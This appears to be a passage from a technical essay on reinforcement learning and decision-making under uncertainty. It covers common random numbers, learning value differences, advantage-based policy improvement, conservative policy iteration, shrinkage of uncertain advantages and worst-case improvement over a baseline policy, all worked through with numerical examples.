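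He expects this in many problems, because luck usually affects the error more than the choice of the first move does. To make that precise, suppose that the average of (*D*′ − *D*)² is at most γ times the average of *D*², for some γ below 1. Now *DD*′ = *D*² + *D*(*D*′ − *D*), and the second term is at least −½*D*² − ½(*D*′ − *D*)². The average of *DD*′ is therefore at least ½(1 − γ) times the average of *D*², which is positive. His version of the method also needs random events whose probabilities don't depend on the situation or the option, such as dice rolls.

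*Using Common Random Numbers for Simulation-based Planning with Rollouts* (Yadav, Maliakkal and colleagues, 2026) proved that sharing random events can increase the variance of an estimated difference. A street trader choosing between umbrellas and ice cream illustrates the paper's counterexample. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Umbrellas earn 10 in rain and nothing in sunshine, while ice cream earns nothing in rain and 8 in sunshine, so umbrellas are better by 1 on average. If the trader simulates the weather separately for each product, the difference in earnings has a variance of 25 + 16 = 41. With the same weather for both, the difference is always 10 or −8, and the variance is 81. The variance is higher because weather that is good for one product is bad for the other, which makes the covariance negative.

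Yadav and colleagues think this structure is uncommon in practice. Sharing all the random events always beat independent simulation in their experiments on practical tasks, including planning pension payments and playing the board game Ludo.

They also offer a safer method for options that differ only in the first *d* steps and follow the same policy afterwards. The agent simulates those *d* steps independently and shares random events from then on. Two runs that reach the same situation at the same time continue identically, which makes the covariance positive. Runs in different situations draw separate events, which add nothing to the covariance. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore never higher than with independent simulation, and it is strictly lower if both options can lead to a common situation from which the later result is still uncertain.

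According to the lecture notes *modern adaptive control and reinforcement learning*, using one set of random events for an entire search keeps the search moving in a consistent direction, but can lead it to policies that look good only because their estimates are very poor. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the search may choose a policy that happens to suit those particular events. Common random numbers also don't correct a simulator's errors in predicting the difference between policies.

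### Accurate values and worse choices

Another reason to predict differences, besides noise, is that a predictor may be too simple to get every value right, so it matters which errors its training reduces. Suppose two states are worth 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5 but rank the states correctly, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 but rank them in the wrong order.

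This comparison comes from Weaver and Baxter (1999). *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* showed that a standard learning method, *temporal-difference learning* or TD(λ), can move from the first kind of error to the second. TD(λ) adjusts predictions of future reward as a program moves from state to state. With a linear predictor and λ = 1, it minimises the average squared error in the values of the states the program visits.

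Their smallest example has two states, A and B. In either state, one action leads to A with probability 0.8 and otherwise to B, while the other leads to B with probability 0.8 and otherwise to A. The only reward is 1 for going from B to B. Each step of delay halves what a reward is worth. The best policy always heads for B, and under it the values satisfy

*V*(A) = 0.4*V*(B) + 0.1*V*(A),
*V*(B) = 0.8[1 + 0.5*V*(B)] + 0.1*V*(A).

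Solving these gives 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

The predictor has a single adjustable number *w*. It estimates A at 2*w* and B at *w*, so it ranks B first only if *w* is negative. But both true values are positive. The program spends 80 per cent of its time in B, so TD(1) minimises

0.2(2*w* − 0.64)² + 0.8(*w* − 1.44)².

The minimum is at *w* = 0.88, which gives estimates of 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B. A program that acts on these estimates heads for A. Training can therefore start with the best policy and end with one under which the true values of A and B are only 0.04 and 0.24.

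Setting *w* to −0.8 would match the difference between the two states' values exactly. The estimates would be −1.6 and −0.8, which are far from the true values but in the correct order. Weaver and Baxter's method, STD(λ), trains the predictor on the difference between the state the program reached and the state it could have reached instead. In their run, *w* approached −0.98 and the program headed for B. The method doesn't arrive at −0.8 because it weights each value by how often the observed policy reaches that state, so its target difference is 0.8 × 1.44 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 1.02 instead of the true 0.8.

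The example depends on a badly matched predictor. If the estimates were 2*w* + *c* and *w* + *c*, TD(1) could get both values exactly right, with *w* = −0.8 and *c* = 2.24. Weaver and Baxter deliberately chose a predictor that could not represent every set of values, and the example doesn't show how often real predictors fail in this way.

Weaver and Baxter's backgammon experiments give some evidence that the problem isn't confined to toy cases. They trained many small networks with TD(λ) and tested them against a fixed opponent. About half got worse for a while before recovering, and all of them ended at a similar level. To study the decline, Weaver and Baxter trained a copy of one network on games that the original played. The copy's win rate fell from 46 to 30 per cent. The estimated error in its values rose at first, but then halved while the win rate was still falling. They report no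 backgammon results for STD(λ), so it's unclear whether learning differences would have prevented the decline.

One test of STD(λ) used the acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging from a bar. A hand-written controller scored about 24.4, and a controller that always did the opposite scored 0.4. The predictor could represent only these two policies, and its one input ranked states in the wrong order. TD(λ) learned the bad policy when trained on the good controller's behavior, while STD(λ) learned the good one. These experiments date from 1999 and used tiny predictors, some of them designed to fail, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it matters for current systems.

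The mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the predictor. Bertsekas points out that the values of different options may include a large amount common to all of them, which can interfere with fitting the small differences that decide the choice. In another of Weaver and Baxter's examples, the best state is worth 12.96 and the other two are worth 12.16, so errors of 4 per cent in opposite directions would be enough to rank a worse state above the best one. Later work on learning relative values includes Melo's *Differential Eligibility Vectors for Advantage Updating and Gradient Methods* and *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning* (2023), which separates the value of a state from the advantage of each action in it.

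### Differential training

Bertsekas had proposed a related method, *differential training*, in 1997. As Weaver and Baxter describe it, two copies of the system run side by side and evolve independently. The predictor learns the difference between the values of their current states by treating the pair as one state and the difference between their rewards as its reward. If *G*(*x*, *y*) is the difference in value between states *x* and *y*, then

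*G*(*x*, *y*) = E[*r_x* − *r_y* + α*G*(*x*′, *y*′)],

where *r_x* and *r_y* are the next rewards, *x*′ and *y*′ are the next states and α is the discount on later rewards. The copies do not share random events, so luck doesn't cancel as it does with common random numbers. The benefit comes from fitting differences instead of levels.

Differential training is designed to learn the true difference, without the distorting weights in STD(λ). But it learns from every pair of states that the two copies occupy, including pairs the program never has to choose between. A system with *n* states has about *n*² pairs, but in many physical systems the number of pairs the program might have to choose between grows only in proportion to *n*.

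Weaver and Baxter built a three-state example in which the irrelevant pairs lead to the wrong choice. The program chooses only in state B, where it can aim for A or C, and it returns to B after either one. The only reward is 1, for leaving C, so the program should aim for C, which it then reaches 90 per cent of the time. If each step halves the value of later rewards, A is worth 0.3, B 0.6 and C 1.3. The predictor estimates these values as *w*, 3*w* and 2*w*, so any positive *w* gives the right choice between A and C. But if the two copies' positions are independent, 83 per cent of the pairs of different states consist of B and C. Since C is worth more than B, fitting those pairs makes *w* negative, and the program aims for A.

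STD(λ) chooses correctly here because it compares only A with C. Weaver and Baxter do not claim that it always does better, and their example depends on how the copies start. The program alternates between B and the other two states, so two copies that both started in B would never be in B and C at the same time. They would learn only from the difference between A and C, so differential training would also choose correctly.

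### The Bayesian reply

One commenter on Christiano's essay objected that predicting differences directly can't help a sufficiently rational agent. *X* has a higher expected value than *Y* exactly when the expected value of *X* − *Y* is above zero. A full joint distribution over both values already determines the distribution of their difference, so a direct comparison adds nothing.

This is correct for a single body of evidence. If *I* stands for everything the agent knows, then

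E[*X* − *Y* | *I*] = E[*X* | *I*] − E[*Y* | *I*].

But Alice and Bob each base their estimate on their own evidence, so the equation doesn't apply to the difference between their estimates. They could fix this by averaging their guesses at what a unit is worth and both using the result. Separate estimates would then rank the interventions correctly, since 110 times any positive number is more than 100 times the same number. The earlier proof that no rule can beat choosing the highest corrected estimate still holds, because it covered only rules that use a given list of estimates, and a list of the two products doesn't include the figures 110 and 100.

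Christiano accepts the equation for probability distributions but doubts that real agents can meet its conditions. Alice and Bob need only one exchange because they guessed at the same quantity. Someone comparing health programmes with education programmes in poor countries may find no step common to both estimates, even though both depend on uncertain judgements about social dynamics and long-term effects. Working out what each estimate implies for the other could be very complicated, and each update may require more updates. Christiano argues that any proof that comparing separate estimates is optimal has to assume that the agent's beliefs use all available information and that the agent has considered every other estimation strategy that might help answer the question. No computable agent can satisfy all the obvious consistency conditions, because it would have to assign every mathematical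 theorem a probability of 1. He suggests looking for weaker conditions that an agent could satisfy and under which maximising expected utility would still be optimal.

This answer is a sound objection to estimating each option separately and picking the highest number, but not to expected utility as a goal. A direct comparison is more evidence about which option has the higher expected utility, and an agent with limited time may learn more from it than from refining two separate estimates. If the agent has both kinds of estimate and knows roughly how accurate they are, it should combine them.

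### What a comparison can leave out

For realistic options, Christiano suggests splitting the comparison into smaller ones. Someone choosing between two health programmes could ask how many more people one of them reaches, and then how much more it does for each person. They may reduce the total error by concentrating on the most important comparisons and treating the programmes as equal in other respects.

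It may also leave out something that decides the matter. Another commenter noted that ways of cutting emissions usually differ in cost as well, and that the money saved by the cheaper one could do good elsewhere. To set emissions against money, Alice and Bob need the worth of a unit after all. Suppose X costs more than Y by an amount that could do 15 units' worth of good elsewhere. X's lead of 10 becomes a deficit of 5, so Y is now the better choice. The chances of choosing correctly are:

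| Method | Equal costs | X costs 15 more |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guesses at the worth of a unit | 63% | 57% |
| Compare emissions only | 100% | 0% |
| One shared guess, with costs included | practically 100% | 99.4% |

Comparing emissions alone is always right when the costs are equal and always wrong when they differ by this much. The shared guess works in both cases because the comparison still includes the worth of a unit and removes only the disagreement about it. A comparison should therefore cancel errors that the options share without dropping factors on which they differ.

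When a difference is hard to estimate, shrinking the estimate toward zero is more accurate than leaving the difference out or using the raw estimate. Suppose the true difference in some factor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's estimate of it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring the factor leaves an average squared error of 1, adding the raw estimate leaves 4, and adding a fifth of the estimate leaves 0.8. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter recommended dropping such terms and others recommended shrinking them. The gain from shrinking over ignoring the factor is small here, so an agent might reasonably decide that making the estimate is too much work.

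### Differences that do not fit together

Separate values always produce a ranking, but separately estimated differences may not. If X leads Y by some amount and Y leads Z by another, X should lead Z by the sum. In the same discussion, a commenter wrote a short program in which X, Y and Z were all worth ½ and each measurement was a random number between 0 and 1. The program measured both options again for each of the three differences. Going around the loop of X, Y and Z, the differences should have added up to 0, but they came to −0.424 because each option's error changed from one comparison to the next. With equally good options and measurements like these, a quarter of the time X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, or the reverse, so no option comes first.

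The agent can remove this inconsistency by finding scores for the three options whose differences are as close as possible to the estimates. If all three comparisons are equally reliable, it adds up the differences around the loop and subtracts a third of the total from each. Suppose X leads Y by 1, Y leads Z by 1 and Z leads X by 0.5. The total is 2.5, so the corrected leads are 0.17 for X over Y, 0.17 for Y over Z and −0.33 for Z over X. X comes first, but its lead over Y is much smaller than the original estimate. The agent now has a separate value for each option again, though the zero point is arbitrary.

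The same requirement applies to learning methods. Dayan and Singh studied programs that learn only the relative values of actions, and showed that in smooth problems these values must be "free of curl", which roughly means that the differences around any small loop add up to zero. A program can improve its policy by enforcing such conditions, without calculating any absolute values. The linear versions of STD(λ) and differential training meet the requirement automatically, because they calculate each difference by subtracting two outputs of the same scoring function.

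Comparing every pair also takes a lot of work. Ten options make 45 pairs, whereas comparing each option with one baseline takes only ten comparisons and always produces a ranking. But the estimated difference between two options then combines the errors of two comparisons. If those errors are independent and each has the same variance as the error in a direct comparison, the variance doubles. An agent whose two best options are close therefore has reason to compare them directly as well.

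## Ranking actions by their advantage over a baseline policy

Comparing every option with one baseline is practical when there are ten options, but the options of an agent that acts repeatedly are whole policies. With ten possible actions in each of 20 situations, it has 10²⁰ policies. Reinforcement-learning programs avoid listing them all by evaluating a change to one action at a time, assuming the agent returns to the baseline immediately afterwards.

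Suppose a workshop has a machine that is either good or worn. Running it for a week earns 10 if it is good and 4 if it is worn. Closing for a week to service it earns nothing but leaves it good for the following week. A good machine has a 50% chance of wearing out during a week of running, and a worn one stays worn until someone services it. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each week of delay. The baseline policy is never to service the machine.

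Under the baseline, a worn machine is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.9² × 4 + …, which adds up to 40. A good one is worth 50.9. These are the values *V*(*s*) in the earlier definition of advantage. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate payoff of action *a* in state *s*, and *s*′ is the next state, then taking *a* once before returning to the baseline is worth

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*V*(*s*′)],

and subtracting *V*(*s*) gives the advantage *A*(*s*, *a*). Servicing a worn machine once is worth 0.9 × 50.9 = 45.8, so its advantage is 5.8. Servicing a good machine is also worth 45.8, which gives an advantage of −5.1. The baseline's own action always has an advantage of zero, or an average of zero if the baseline chooses at random among several.

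### The policy improvement theorem

These numbers suggest servicing the machine whenever it is worn. But each was calculated as if the workshop would service the machine at most once, and the new policy would service it repeatedly. The policy improvement theorem justifies extending the result to repeated servicing. If a new policy chooses an action with an advantage of at least zero in every state, it is at least as good as the baseline from every starting state.

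To prove this, suppose the agent follows the new policy for one step and then the baseline. By assumption, this is worth at least *V*(*s*). Suppose instead it follows the new policy for two steps before the baseline. After the first step it is in some state *s*′, where one more step of the new policy is again worth at least *V*(*s*′), so two steps are worth at least as much as one. Similarly, three steps are worth at least as much as two, and so on. Because of discounting, what happens after step *k* counts for less and less as *k* grows, so the value of following the new policy for *k* steps approaches the value of following it forever. That value is therefore at least *V*(*s*).

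For the workshop, the new policy is worth 69.0 when starting with a good machine and 62.1 when starting with a worn one. The gain when starting with a worn machine is 22.1, almost four times the advantage of a single service.

### The states that the new policy visits

The exact gain comes from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford used to analyse approximate methods. On average, the advantage of an action is the reward plus γ*V*(*s*′) minus *V*(*s*). Add up the advantages along a run of the new policy, discounting each by its delay. The value added for each later state cancels the value subtracted at the next step, leaving only the rewards minus the starting value. If the run passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and *V*′ is the value of the new policy, then

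*V*′(*s*₀) − *V*(*s*₀) = E[*A*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*A*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*A*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …].

The advantages are measured against the baseline but averaged over the states that the *new* policy visits, and data from the baseline contains a different mix of states. Suppose a visit to the worn state *t* weeks from now counts as 0.9ᵗ visits. Starting from a worn machine, the new policy makes 3.79 visits, and multiplying by the advantage of 5.82 gives the true gain of 22.1. Under the baseline, the machine stays worn and makes 10 visits, so an agent that used the baseline's visits would predict a gain of 58.2.

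In that example the prediction is too high but has the right sign, which the theorem guarantees when no advantage is negative. If the new policy makes some states worse, the sign can be wrong too. Suppose its actions have an advantage of 1 in an ordinary state and −5 in a dangerous one. The baseline spends 99 per cent of its discounted time in the ordinary state, so the average advantage in its data is 0.94. With γ = 0.9, the predicted gain is 9.4. But if the new policy spends half its discounted time in the dangerous state, its average advantage is −2 and it loses 20. The advantages are exact, but the prediction is wrong because it weights them by the time the baseline spends in each state instead of the time the new policy spends there.

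### How small errors add up

The advantages are usually estimates. Suppose none of them is off by more than *e*, and the agent follows the *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. The baseline's own actions have a true average advantage of zero, so their estimates average at least −*e*. The highest estimate in the state is therefore at least −*e* as well, and the true advantage of the chosen action is at least −2*e*. By the performance difference lemma, the greedy policy falls short of the baseline by at most

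2*e*(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2*e*/(1 − γ).

With *e* = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 20, and a problem with a single state can reach it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0.8. The baseline always takes the first action, so its value is 100. Taking the second action once and then returning to the baseline has a value of 99.8. Errors of 0.1 in opposite directions, about 0.1% of the predicted values, make the two actions look equally good. An agent that then takes the second action every time gets 80 and loses a fifth of the total.

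Kakade and Langford quote a similar bound for an agent that estimates the values of states and looks one step ahead. If those estimates are off by at most *e*, the loss is at most 2γ*e*/(1 − γ), or 19.8 with the same numbers. The extra γ appears because the error is in the value of the next state, which the agent discounts once.

An agent can halve the first bound by including the baseline as an option with an advantage of exactly zero. The action it chooses then has an estimated advantage of at least zero and a true advantage of at least −*e*, so in the example it can do at most 10 worse than the baseline. If it departs from the baseline only when the estimated advantage exceeds *e*, it can't do worse than the baseline, which is the idea behind rules that require assured improvement.

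Error common to all the actions in a state still does no harm, so the bound holds as long as the part of the error that differs between actions is at most *e*. In the workshop, undervaluing good and worn machines alike by 10 lowers the estimates for running and servicing by 9 each. But undervaluing only good machines by 10 lowers the estimate for servicing a worn one from 45.8 to 36.8, below the 40 for running it, so the workshop never services its machine. Differential training is meant to reduce this kind of error.

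### Rollout

An agent with a simulator can estimate advantages when it needs them. Rollout, which the backgammon program used to score moves, becomes a complete method of choosing actions if the simulations follow the baseline after the first action. The agent takes the action with the best average result, then does the same in the next state. Bertsekas (2021) explains in *On-Line Policy Iteration for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming* that this produces the same policy as the first round of *policy iteration*, in which the agent evaluates a policy, replaces it with the greedy one, and repeats. He says that rollout is known to perform well in practice, and links this to its equivalence to one step of Newton's method for solving equations.

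With exact estimates, a rollout policy does at least as well as its own simulations predict. In the workshop's simulations, servicing a worn machine is worth 45.8, because the machine is never serviced again. But the workshop will run the same simulations the next time the machine wears out and service it again, so the true value is 62.1.

With rollout, the agent also needs accurate estimates only in the states it visits, and it can control their accuracy through the number of simulations, as *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) points out. High accuracy can still take many simulations. If one simulated result has a standard deviation of 10, an average with a standard error of 0.1 takes 10,000 simulations for each action, or fewer if the actions share random events. More simulations don't correct errors in the simulator itself.

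Simulating the baseline to the end is one way to estimate what follows an action. Bertsekas and Li (2025), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, also list solving a simpler version of the problem exactly and training a neural network to predict the remaining cost. Both are faster when choosing an action, but they reintroduce errors that can favour one action over another.

### Conservative policy iteration

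An agent without a simulator can reduce the mismatch between old data and new states by changing its policy only a little. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that similar policies lead to similar states, so the action values of one are a good guide to the performance of the other. In conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced, the agent follows a candidate policy with probability α at each step and the baseline policy otherwise.

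Let *P* be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the *baseline* visits, which the agent can estimate from its existing data. Let *m* be the largest size, positive or negative, of the candidate's advantage in any state. Kakade and Langford proved that the gain from mixing is at least

[α/(1 − γ)] × [*P* − 2αγ*m*/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first term is what the agent would gain if the mix of states stayed the same. Until the mixed policy first takes one of the candidate's actions, it behaves exactly like the baseline, so the old data describe its states correctly. The probability that it has taken none of them after *t* steps is (1 − α)ᵗ. Once it takes one, the state could be anywhere, and the second term subtracts the largest loss that could result. When α is small, this loss is roughly proportional to α², so a small enough α always gives a gain if *P* is positive.

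In the example with the dangerous state, *P* is 0.94, *m* is 5 and γ is 0.9. The formula guarantees a gain only if α is below about 0.0115. The best guarantee is at α = 0.0056, where the agent follows the candidate about once in 180 steps and gains at least 0.026. A full switch appeared to offer a gain of 9.4 but lost 20. Mixing avoids that loss but guarantees very little progress. Kakade and Langford say the bound is exact for every α in some two-state problem, so a better proof could not raise the guarantee without more information about the problem.

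The full procedure repeats this step. In each round, the agent finds a candidate, collects data to estimate *P*, and stops if *P* is too small to distinguish from error. Otherwise it mixes and starts again. If rewards and rescaled values lie between 0 and 1, and each candidate's *P* is within 0.1 of the highest possible, the procedure ends after at most 7,200 rounds. The agent can make the probability that every round is an improvement as high as it likes by collecting more data. To find suitable candidates, the agent needs advantage estimates that are accurate on *average* over the states it visits, a much weaker condition than the worst-case accuracy in the bound for the greedy policy.

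*A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* notes that its own method and conservative policy iteration may both fail to improve a policy if the error in evaluating it is very large. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adds that no version of conservative policy iteration keeps its step-by-step guarantee with function approximation, which uses a fitted formula or network instead of a separate entry for every state. Most large problems need function approximation, so for them conservative policy iteration is better supported as a sensible precaution than as a source of guarantees.

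### Treating the advantage as uncertain

Conservative policy iteration uses one α for everything, even if the agent knows some advantages well and others hardly at all. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, propose a method that adjusts the change for each action separately. It shrinks each estimated advantage *Â*(*a*) towards a prior mean of zero. The weight on the estimate is the one derived earlier, with σ²(*a*) for the variance of its error and τ² for the variance of the prior:

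*w*(*a*) = τ²/(τ² + σ²(*a*)).

If π(*a*) is the baseline's probability of taking action *a*, the new probability is proportional to

π(*a*) exp[*w*(*a*)*Â*(*a*)/β].

This choice maximises the average shrunken advantage minus a penalty for distance from the baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier shrinkage example, the untested and well-measured options have estimated advantages of 3 and 1.5, which shrink to 0.6 and 1.2. If the baseline chooses them equally often and β is 1, the new policy chooses the well-measured option 1.8 times as often as the untested one. Without shrinkage, it would choose the untested option 4.5 times as often as the well-measured one.

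The method needs advantages and would fail with raw action values, as a two-action example from Oren and colleagues shows. The actions are worth 1 and 2, and the baseline takes them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the baseline is worth 1.7 and the advantages are −0.7 and 0.3. In the example, *w*/β is 10 for the worse action and 1 for the better one. With advantages, the new policy takes the better action 99.97 per cent of the time. With raw values in the same formula, it takes the worse action more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

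Subtracting a baseline changes which action the agent chooses because the method multiplies each action's advantage by a different weight, so the subtracted amount no longer cancels. In terms of corrected expected utility, the agent shrinks its estimates towards the baseline's value instead of an arbitrary zero, so the baseline's value is the prior mean. That is reasonable if untried actions are typically about as good as what the agent already does. It would be a poor prior if the agent had good reason to think its baseline was unusually bad, or if the baseline were so refined that most departures made things worse.

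Oren and colleagues first tested the method in 20 randomly generated grid mazes. They calculated the exact value of each action, added random errors and told the agent how large the errors typically were for each action. Their method did better than greedy choice, a version with the same weight for every action, and a variant of conservative policy iteration. Its lead grew as the errors became larger. It also beat pessimistic rules, which lower each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty, whereas shrinkage makes an uncertain bad estimate less bad. In a second version of the test, the errors were biased as well as random. The method still did best, but its lead was smaller and no longer grew much with the errors.

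They then added it to existing learning programs, which have to estimate their own uncertainty. In 9 × 9 Go, the program treated the variance of an estimate as inversely proportional to how often its search had tried the move. Averaged over five training runs, it was 108 Elo points stronger than the original, or a score of about 65 per cent against it. When the programs also predicted the value of each move separately, the difference rose to 277 points, or about 83 per cent. In a test where all the programs used the same trained network, the version without those separate predictions lost its advantage when the search was limited to 8 or 24 simulations.

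Results also improved on average across ten tasks with simulated robots, and across four tasks in which a program learns only from recorded data. The recorded-data results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one, were less even:

| Task | Original program | With uncertain advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Hopper | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Walker | 78.8 | 84.7 |
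| Ant | 17.1 | 40.2 |

About four-fifths of the total gain comes from one task, and there was no gain on hopper. Oren and colleagues also tuned two extra settings in the new versions but left the original programs' settings unchanged. Some of the improvement could therefore come from tuning, although using the same pair of settings for all four tasks gave almost the same scores.

In the robot and recorded-data tasks, each program had two value predictors and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. Each predictor estimated the difference in value between the new action and the baseline, so any error that affected both actions equally canceled out before the comparison. The basic theory instead assumes that the errors in the action values are independent.

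That is one of several simplifications. Another is that the prior ignores the requirement that advantages average zero under the baseline. Suppose the baseline takes one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the errors in their values are independent with a variance of 1, and τ² is also 1. The method shrinks the common action's advantage by 2 per cent and the rare action's by 62 per cent. But both advantages depend only on the gap between the two values, so a full Bayesian calculation would shrink them by the same proportion. With two actions, the difference in shrinkage affects only how far the policy moves, but with more it could affect which action gains most. The method is optimal for Oren and colleagues' simplified objective, as they acknowledge, and other assumptions would lead to other methods. Their proof that it eventually finds the best policy requires the random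 errors to shrink to zero.

### When a plan needs two changes

An agent that knows the exact advantage of every action can still miss a good plan, as the earlier hospital scanner example suggested. Ignoring discounting, suppose that buying the scanner without ordering scans is worse than current practice by 1, while buying it and ordering scans is better by 10. The advantage of buying is then −1, so a hospital that ranks actions by advantage doesn't buy the scanner.

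Once the scanner is in place, ordering scans raises the total from −1 to 10, an advantage of 11. By the performance difference lemma, the advantages of the two changes sum to the gain from the whole plan, −1 + 11 = 10. The hospital misses this gain because it judges each change separately and requires the first to be worthwhile on its own.

Policy iteration finds the plan on the second round:

| Round | Advantage of buying | Advantage of ordering scans once the hospital has a scanner | Change to the policy |
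|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 11 | Order scans if there is a scanner |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | Buy the scanner |

After the first round, the policy includes instructions for using a scanner that the hospital doesn't own. This changes nothing in practice, but it makes the scanner worth buying in the second round. A longer plan in which only the last step brings a benefit takes one round per step, because the improvement spreads backwards from the end.

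The first round works only if the hospital evaluates a state that its baseline never reaches. An agent that updates its policy only in the states it visits can stay stuck forever, as in a three-state example from Bertsekas. Moving from state 1 to state 2 carries a penalty of 1, and staying in state 3 carries a penalty of 10. The moves from 1 to 3, from 2 to 1 or 3, and from 3 to 2 carry no penalty. The baseline alternates between 1 and 2, and would stay in 3 if it got there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total penalty from state 1 is 5.3. Moving to state 3 appears to bring a total of 90, because the agent assumes that it would then stay there and incur 10 at every step. So it never goes to 3, and never discovers that it could leave without penalty.

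Bertsekas proved that if the agent updates only the states it visits, the policy never gets worse and eventually becomes optimal given what it does everywhere else. To reach the best policy overall, he has the agent also update a randomly chosen state at each step. A single update in state 3 fixes the example. The policy then moves from state 3 to state 2, which reduces the cost of starting in state 3 to 4.3, so moving from 1 to 3 now costs 3.8, less than 5.3.

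A baseline policy can take too long to reach the right states by chance. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states with a goal at one end. In each state, two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until it gets there, its data contain no evidence that any action is better than another. Kakade and Langford therefore assume that the agent can restart from a range of states it chooses. Their bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one is proportional to the largest ratio, across states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to that state's share of the agent's data. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 100. For the hospital that has never had a scanner, the ratio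 is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of which states a good policy would visit to decide where to restart.

A related problem can arise when an agent faces the same decision repeatedly. In an example from Oren and colleagues, one action ends the process with no reward, a second ends it with a reward of 10, and a third gives a reward of 9 and lets the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9, and the baseline takes the first action. The advantages are 0, 10 and 9, so the greedy policy takes the second action. Taking the third action every time would be worth 90, but its advantage includes only one reward of 9. In the second round of policy improvement, the baseline takes the second action. Taking the third action once is then worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, so the agent switches to it.

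Evaluating several changes together avoids the extra rounds. Oren and colleagues prove that when the agent may change its policy only in a given set of states, solving a smaller decision problem made up of those states gives the best possible improvement. If the set includes both the purchase and the use of the scanner, solving that problem finds the gain of 10 in one round. But the number of combinations to consider can be large. A plan of five steps with ten possible actions at each has 100,000 versions, even if each action has only one possible outcome.

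However the agent looks for such plans, it has to predict what happens in states where it has little or no data. The hospital has never ordered a scan, so its estimate of 11 could be badly wrong. If it can tell at once whether the new protocol works, and go back to the old one if not, it loses at most 1 by trying. By expected utility, the scanner is worth buying if the chance of success is above 1 in 11, but the advantage of buying it is −1 whatever that chance is.

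## Leaving the baseline only when improvement is assured

The hospital may have no idea whether the scanner's chance of success is above 1 in 11. A cautious agent changes its policy only if the new one would be better under every model it considers possible, so it wouldn't buy the scanner.

Petrik and colleagues turned this caution into a rule for choosing among policies. Write ρ(π, ξ) for the return of policy π under model ξ, and π_B for the baseline. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

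min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)],

which is the policy's worst-case advantage. The baseline's own worst-case advantage is zero, so the highest one available is never negative. If the true model is among those the agent considers, the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline.

### The same model for both policies

The four options introduced at the start have these scores:

| Option | Advantage under model 1 | Advantage under model 2 | Worst-case advantage | Worst value |
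|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Small change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe | −5 | 3 | −5 | 5 |
| Bold | 20 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Small change ranks first by worst-case advantage, and Safe ranks first by worst-case value. If model 1 is true, an agent that chose Safe would be 5 worse off than with the baseline.

A common statistical test compares the new policy's lowest possible return with the baseline's highest. Small change fails this test because its lowest return is 3 and the baseline's highest is 10. But those two returns come from different models, and Small change is better by 1 under both. The baseline would also fail the test if compared with itself, because its lowest return is 2 and its highest is 10.

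Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rules out the best policy. The baseline earns nothing on its first step, while a better policy earns 1. Both then reach the same uncertain situation and take the same action, which earns 10 under one model and −10 under the other. The better policy returns 11 or −9, and the baseline returns 10 or −10. The improvement is 1 under either model, but the test compares the better policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10. The first step's gain, and so the missed improvement, can be arbitrarily large if the later uncertainty is larger still.

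### Choosing by lottery

An agent can sometimes assure itself of a larger gain by choosing at random. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline returns 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One alternative returns 3 and 1, and another returns 2 and 2. Each gains 1 under one model and nothing under the other, so neither has a positive worst-case advantage. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gains ½ on average under both models.

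In the four-option table, the best lottery takes Safe with probability 21/29 and Bold with probability 8/29. Its average gain under model 1 is

(21 × −5 + 8 × 20)/29 = 55/29,

and under model 2 it is

(21 × 3 + 8 × −1)/29 = 55/29,

or about 1.90. No lottery can assure more than this. If model 1 had a probability of 4/29, Safe and Bold would each have an expected advantage of 55/29, and the other two options would have less. The expected advantage of any lottery would then be at most 55/29, so its gain under at least one of the models must be no higher than that.

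The gain is assured only on average across possible draws. If model 1 is true, the agent has a 72 per cent chance of drawing Safe and ending up 5 below the baseline. A company with thousands of customers could make a separate draw for each and come close to the average gain. A hospital making a single purchase gets only one draw, so it might reasonably prefer the certain gain of 1 from Small change.

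### What the assurance costs

If the two models are equally likely, Bold gains 9.5 on average. An agent that picks a single option by worst-case advantage instead accepts a gain of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

If Bold were worth 3,000 under model 1 instead of 30, Small change would still have the highest worst-case advantage. Bold would come up even less often in the best lottery, about once in 375 draws, and the lottery's assured gain would rise only from 1.90 to 2.99. A tiny chance of 3,000 is enough to offset Safe's loss under model 1, and taking Bold more often would only reduce the gain under model 2.

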